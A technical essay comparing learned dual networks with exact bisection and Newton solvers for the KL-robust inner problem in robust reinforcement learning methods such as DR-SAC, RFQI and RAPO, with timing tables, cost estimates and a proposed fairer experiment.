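| Version | Training steps | Minutes | Seconds per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.010 |
| DR-SAC, learned β | 10,000 | 4.7 | 0.028 |
| DR-SAC, exact β | 8,000 | 260 | 1.95 |

The exact version took 55 times as long as the learned one in total and 69 times as long per step.

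Both robust versions used a radius of 0.5 and were then tested with changes to the pendulum's mass or length. They performed almost identically when the mass changed by less than 120%, and the learned version did better when the length changed by less than 30%. Cui and colleagues claim comparable or better robustness only for small changes like these.

The network didn't obviously hurt performance on this task, but that is weak evidence that it found the right β. The exact version trained for 20% fewer steps. The pendulum is also deterministic, so the correct β may be close to zero everywhere. The two policies could then perform alike because neither faced much of an adversary. KL residuals would help settle this, but Cui and colleagues don't report them for either version.

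### What an exact solution should cost

By the earlier estimate, the exact version took roughly 8 milliseconds per inner problem, far more than the arithmetic requires. Cui and colleagues don't name the SciPy routine or say whether the calls ran one at a time.

With 16 next states and η between 0 and 100, thirty bisection steps shrink the interval for η to a width of about 10⁻⁷. Each step computes exp(−ηV) for 16 values, so the search needs 480 exponentials and roughly 1,000 multiplications. At 10 nanoseconds per exponential, a plausible figure for one processor core, the search takes about 5 microseconds. The SciPy version took about 1,500 times as long, probably because of overhead from calling Python functions and moving data.

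A network's forward pass takes more arithmetic than the search. For Walker2d, with 17 sensor readings and 6 motor commands as inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output, it needs

23 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 ≈ 70,000 multiplications

Bisection takes less computation than the network unless one exponential takes nearly as much as 150 multiplications. The network also needs training. A gradient step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so five steps on a network of this size add about a million multiplications per pair.

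Both methods also need the value of every next state, because the critic's target uses those values regardless of how the algorithm finds η. Evaluating 16 next states with a critic of the same size takes about 1.1 million multiplications, and RAPO also has to simulate those states. Finding η is a small part of the total computation in both methods.

These counts understate how long bisection takes on a graphics card, where the 30 steps have to run one after another and each small operation takes time to start. If each step involves eight operations and each takes 10 microseconds to start, the search would take 2.4 milliseconds for a whole batch of 256 pairs. Over 8,000 training steps, that comes to 19 seconds, compared with 260 minutes for the SciPy version. The learned version added three minutes to SAC's training time, including time for the autoencoder. A batched exact version would probably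 have finished in about the same time as the learned one.

Root finding at every step seems practical for a KL ball with sampled next states, although Kim and Sreenath call it "computationally prohibitive". A run with a million transitions contains a million inner problems, which one processor core could solve in about five seconds once it has the next-state values. Even the 256 million problems in a million DR-SAC updates would take about 20 minutes.

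Panaganti and colleagues similarly consider it infeasible to solve for every state–action pair, even in problems of moderate size. This is true of a large table, where the algorithm has to update every entry, but deep reinforcement learning only needs solutions for the pairs in its batches.

### When the network is the slow part

RFQI and DR-SAC both learn a dual function, but their training times differ greatly. Cui and colleagues timed them and their non-robust counterparts, fitted Q-iteration (FQI) and SAC, on the same hardware. The times are in minutes.

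| Task | SAC | DR-SAC | FQI | RFQI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart and pole | 2 | 4 | 7 | 93 |
| Lunar lander | 16 | 36 | 17 | 238 |
| Two-jointed arm | 13 | 32 | 14 | 159 |

Adding robustness roughly doubled SAC's training time but made FQI's 11 to 14 times longer. A likely explanation, from Cui and colleagues' appendix, is that RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps on the dual network per update, while DR-SAC takes five. Cui and colleagues list the saving over RFQI as a benefit of replacing many scalar problems with one learned function, but that can't be the reason, since RFQI does the same thing.

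In the lunar lander test, RFQI's running time fell from 139 minutes with 100 steps to 21 minutes with 10 and 12 minutes with five. Its reward fell by at most 27%, since all five scores in this comparison, including DR-SAC's, lie between 175.9 and 240.0.

The timings suggest that something besides the number of dual steps changed. Going from five steps to 100 added about 1.3 minutes per step. At that rate, 1,000 steps would have taken more than 1,300 minutes, but they took 238. RFQI with five steps also finished sooner than FQI, which has no dual network to train. If the shorter runs included fewer critic updates, for example, some of the lost performance would come from less training overall rather than a less accurate dual function.

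A total variation method wouldn't need gradient steps if it had several next states per state-action pair. The dual objective is piecewise linear, so the best threshold is one of the sampled values, and the algorithm can find it by sorting. With 16 next states and ρ = 0.1, it is the second-highest value. RFQI has only one recorded next state per pair, but DR-SAC's autoencoder could supply the rest. Comparing the two divergences this way would remove the difference in step counts.

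### RAPO without AdvNet

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO with and without AdvNet on Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The full method kept the highest returns when physical parameters moved outside the training range. Removing either AdvNet or the second adversary, which reweights the simulators, lowered robustness, and removing both lowered it most.

The version without AdvNet computes η by root finding, with a cap on iterations to keep the computation feasible. In the main text, they attribute its weaker results to this cap but don't say how many iterations it allows.

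The limit would have to be very low to matter much, at least with a sensible search. Suppose the solver bisects log η, starting with η between 0.001 and 100. After five steps, the midpoint is within a factor of 1.2 of η*. For normally distributed values, this loses at most 1.6% of the distance between the mean and the robust value. After ten steps, the loss is below 0.002%.

Bisecting η itself is less accurate. With the same ten steps on the range 0 to 100, the solver would return 0.049 for the bad landing discussed earlier, where η* is 0.022, making the target about 2.9 too low. A poor choice of scale could therefore have hurt the exact version, but this fault in the solver's design is easy to fix.

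The appendix describes a different experiment, in which root finding chooses one inverse temperature per update to weight the simulators by how far the critic's estimates fall short in each. This version has no separate η for each state–action pair. Kim and Sreenath say that it captures dynamics that are harmful overall but misses weaknesses specific to particular trajectories. If they ran this version, the result supports having an adversary at each state–action pair but isn't evidence about whether a network should replace the solver.

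The main-text description also has a problem, because RAPO's listing applies bisection to AdvNet's output too before computing the critic's target. If both searches converge on the same next states, they find the same η and produce the same targets. The two versions should then train almost identically, and a clear difference between them would need another cause. Kim and Sreenath don't report how long the version without AdvNet took to train, so the experiment doesn't show a saving in time either.

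### Problems without a cheap exact solution

The arithmetic above assumes several next states per state-action pair and only one number to find. Offline data with a single recorded next state per pair doesn't meet the first condition. Solving exactly for each record is then useless, but a network like RFQI's helps by pooling similar pairs. This benefit is statistical, so it would remain even with unlimited computation.

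High-dimensional perturbations fail the second condition. The action-robust method of Nie and colleagues searches for the worst disturbance with 15 to 20 gradient steps per sample. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the critic, which take about 140,000 multiplications for a critic of the size used above. Twenty steps take 2.8 million, about 40 times as many as one pass through an adversary network. The search can also stop at a local minimum, so it isn't an exact method.

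One version of VALT, the observation-robust method, searches for each false observation, while the other uses a network. In the results given earlier, each did better on two of the four tasks. This is close to a direct comparison for perturbations, but the versions also use different mixtures of noise and worst case, so the scores don't isolate the effect of amortisation.

The case for learning the adversary is even stronger when horizons are long. Without a critic to account for later consequences, finding an exact adversary would take a full reinforcement-learning run for every policy update, so keeping the adversary's weights between updates is the obvious way to save computation.

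A dual network can also save computation when the algorithm needs the dual parameter but not the robust target. For example, DR-SPCRL averages β over a batch to set its radius. A trained network can compute that average without next states, whereas a solver would need a sample of next states for every state-action pair.

### Correcting the network's output

A solver can also start from a network's prediction of η and correct it with a few of the Newton steps described earlier.

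For the coin with ε = 0.1, suppose the network outputs 0.6, well below the correct 0.943. The tilted chance of V = 1 is 0.354, so the variance is 0.354 × 0.646 = 0.229, and the KL divergence is 0.043. The Newton step gives

η = 0.6 − (0.043 − 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.229) ≈ 1.015

This overshoots, and a second step brings η back to 0.945.

| | η | KL divergence | Tilted chance of V = 1 | φ(η) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
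| Network's output | 0.600 | 0.043 | 0.354 | 0.2594 |
| After one step | 1.015 | 0.114 | 0.266 | 0.2797 |
| After two steps | 0.945 | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.2802 |

One step removes almost all of the error in the value. The tilted probability needs the second step, which matters if the algorithm also samples rollouts from the tilted distribution.

Newton's method can fail when the network's estimate of η is far from η*, as it did earlier for the coin when started from η = 10. Multiplying η by √(ε/KL) first is safer. For normally distributed values, this reaches η* in one step because the divergence is proportional to η². For the coin, repeating the step moves η from 10 to 3.80, then 1.57, then 1.03, which is close enough for Newton's method. Bisection remains the fallback for distributions where neither works.

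With 16 next states, each Newton step needs 16 exponentials, so two steps need 32, compared with 480 for full bisection. But the network's forward pass takes more computation than the exponentials it saves. The approximation √(2ε)/σ, computed from the sampled values, provides a starting value without a network. For the coin, it gives 0.894, and one Newton step takes it to 0.944. A method that replays stored data could instead save the last η with each record and start from that. For a KL ball, a network would have to outperform these simple alternatives to justify its training.

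Correction can even make the estimate worse when there are few sampled next states, because refitting η to each sample adds the optimism described earlier. A well-trained network can learn an η that suits the underlying distribution, and Newton steps would then fit it to noise in the sample. The difference shrinks as the sample grows, so the decision to correct should depend on the number of next states.

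### A fairer test

The experiments so far leave out the most informative comparison, which is between a network and a well-implemented solver on the same inner problem. A fair test would train several versions of one agent that differ only in how they find η:

- a batched solver that bisects log η on the graphics card
- a network alone
- a network followed by two Newton steps
- the formula √(2ε)/σ followed by two Newton steps

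All four would share the same policy and critic designs, radius, and number of next states. RAPO would also need the same number of simulators in each version. In Kim and Sreenath's sensitivity tests, raising that number from 4 to 16 increased Ant's normalised return from 0.50 to 0.62, so a difference in the number of simulators could easily hide the effect of the solver.

The task needs random transitions, because otherwise there is nothing to reweight. A pendulum that receives a random torque at every step would work. It would also be simple enough to calculate nearly exact robust values separately on a fine grid of states.

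The learned and exact versions should get the same wall-clock time, including time spent training the network. A second comparison at an equal number of critic updates would separate the quality of each update from its speed. In the DR-SAC experiment, the two versions differed in both wall-clock time and number of steps.

The KL residuals should come from fresh next states, perhaps 1,000 for each of a few hundred pairs, because a solver always looks accurate on the sample it fitted. For normally distributed values, a divergence of 4ε means η is twice its correct value, and ε/4 means it is half. An average could hide large errors in rare situations, so the results should list near-falls separately.

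The last step is to freeze each policy and optimise a new adversary against it. Cui and colleagues and Kim and Sreenath tested their policies mainly on preset changes, such as a longer pendulum or a heavier robot. Those tests are useful, but the changes may not resemble the worst case in the KL ball. For each frozen policy, a new robust critic can be trained to convergence using bisection and a large sample of next states. Apart from sampling and fitting errors, the critic's value is a lower bound on the policy's robust value. Rollouts in the critic's tilted model give an upper bound, because that model belongs to the uncertainty set. If the two bounds are close, they show how robust the policy is, whichever solver trained it.

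The test would also need more runs than usual. On Walker2d, with 16 simulators and 16 next states, RAPO's normalised return had a standard deviation of 0.05 across five runs. With five runs per version, the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 0.03, so a true difference of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. Twenty runs per version would halve the standard error.
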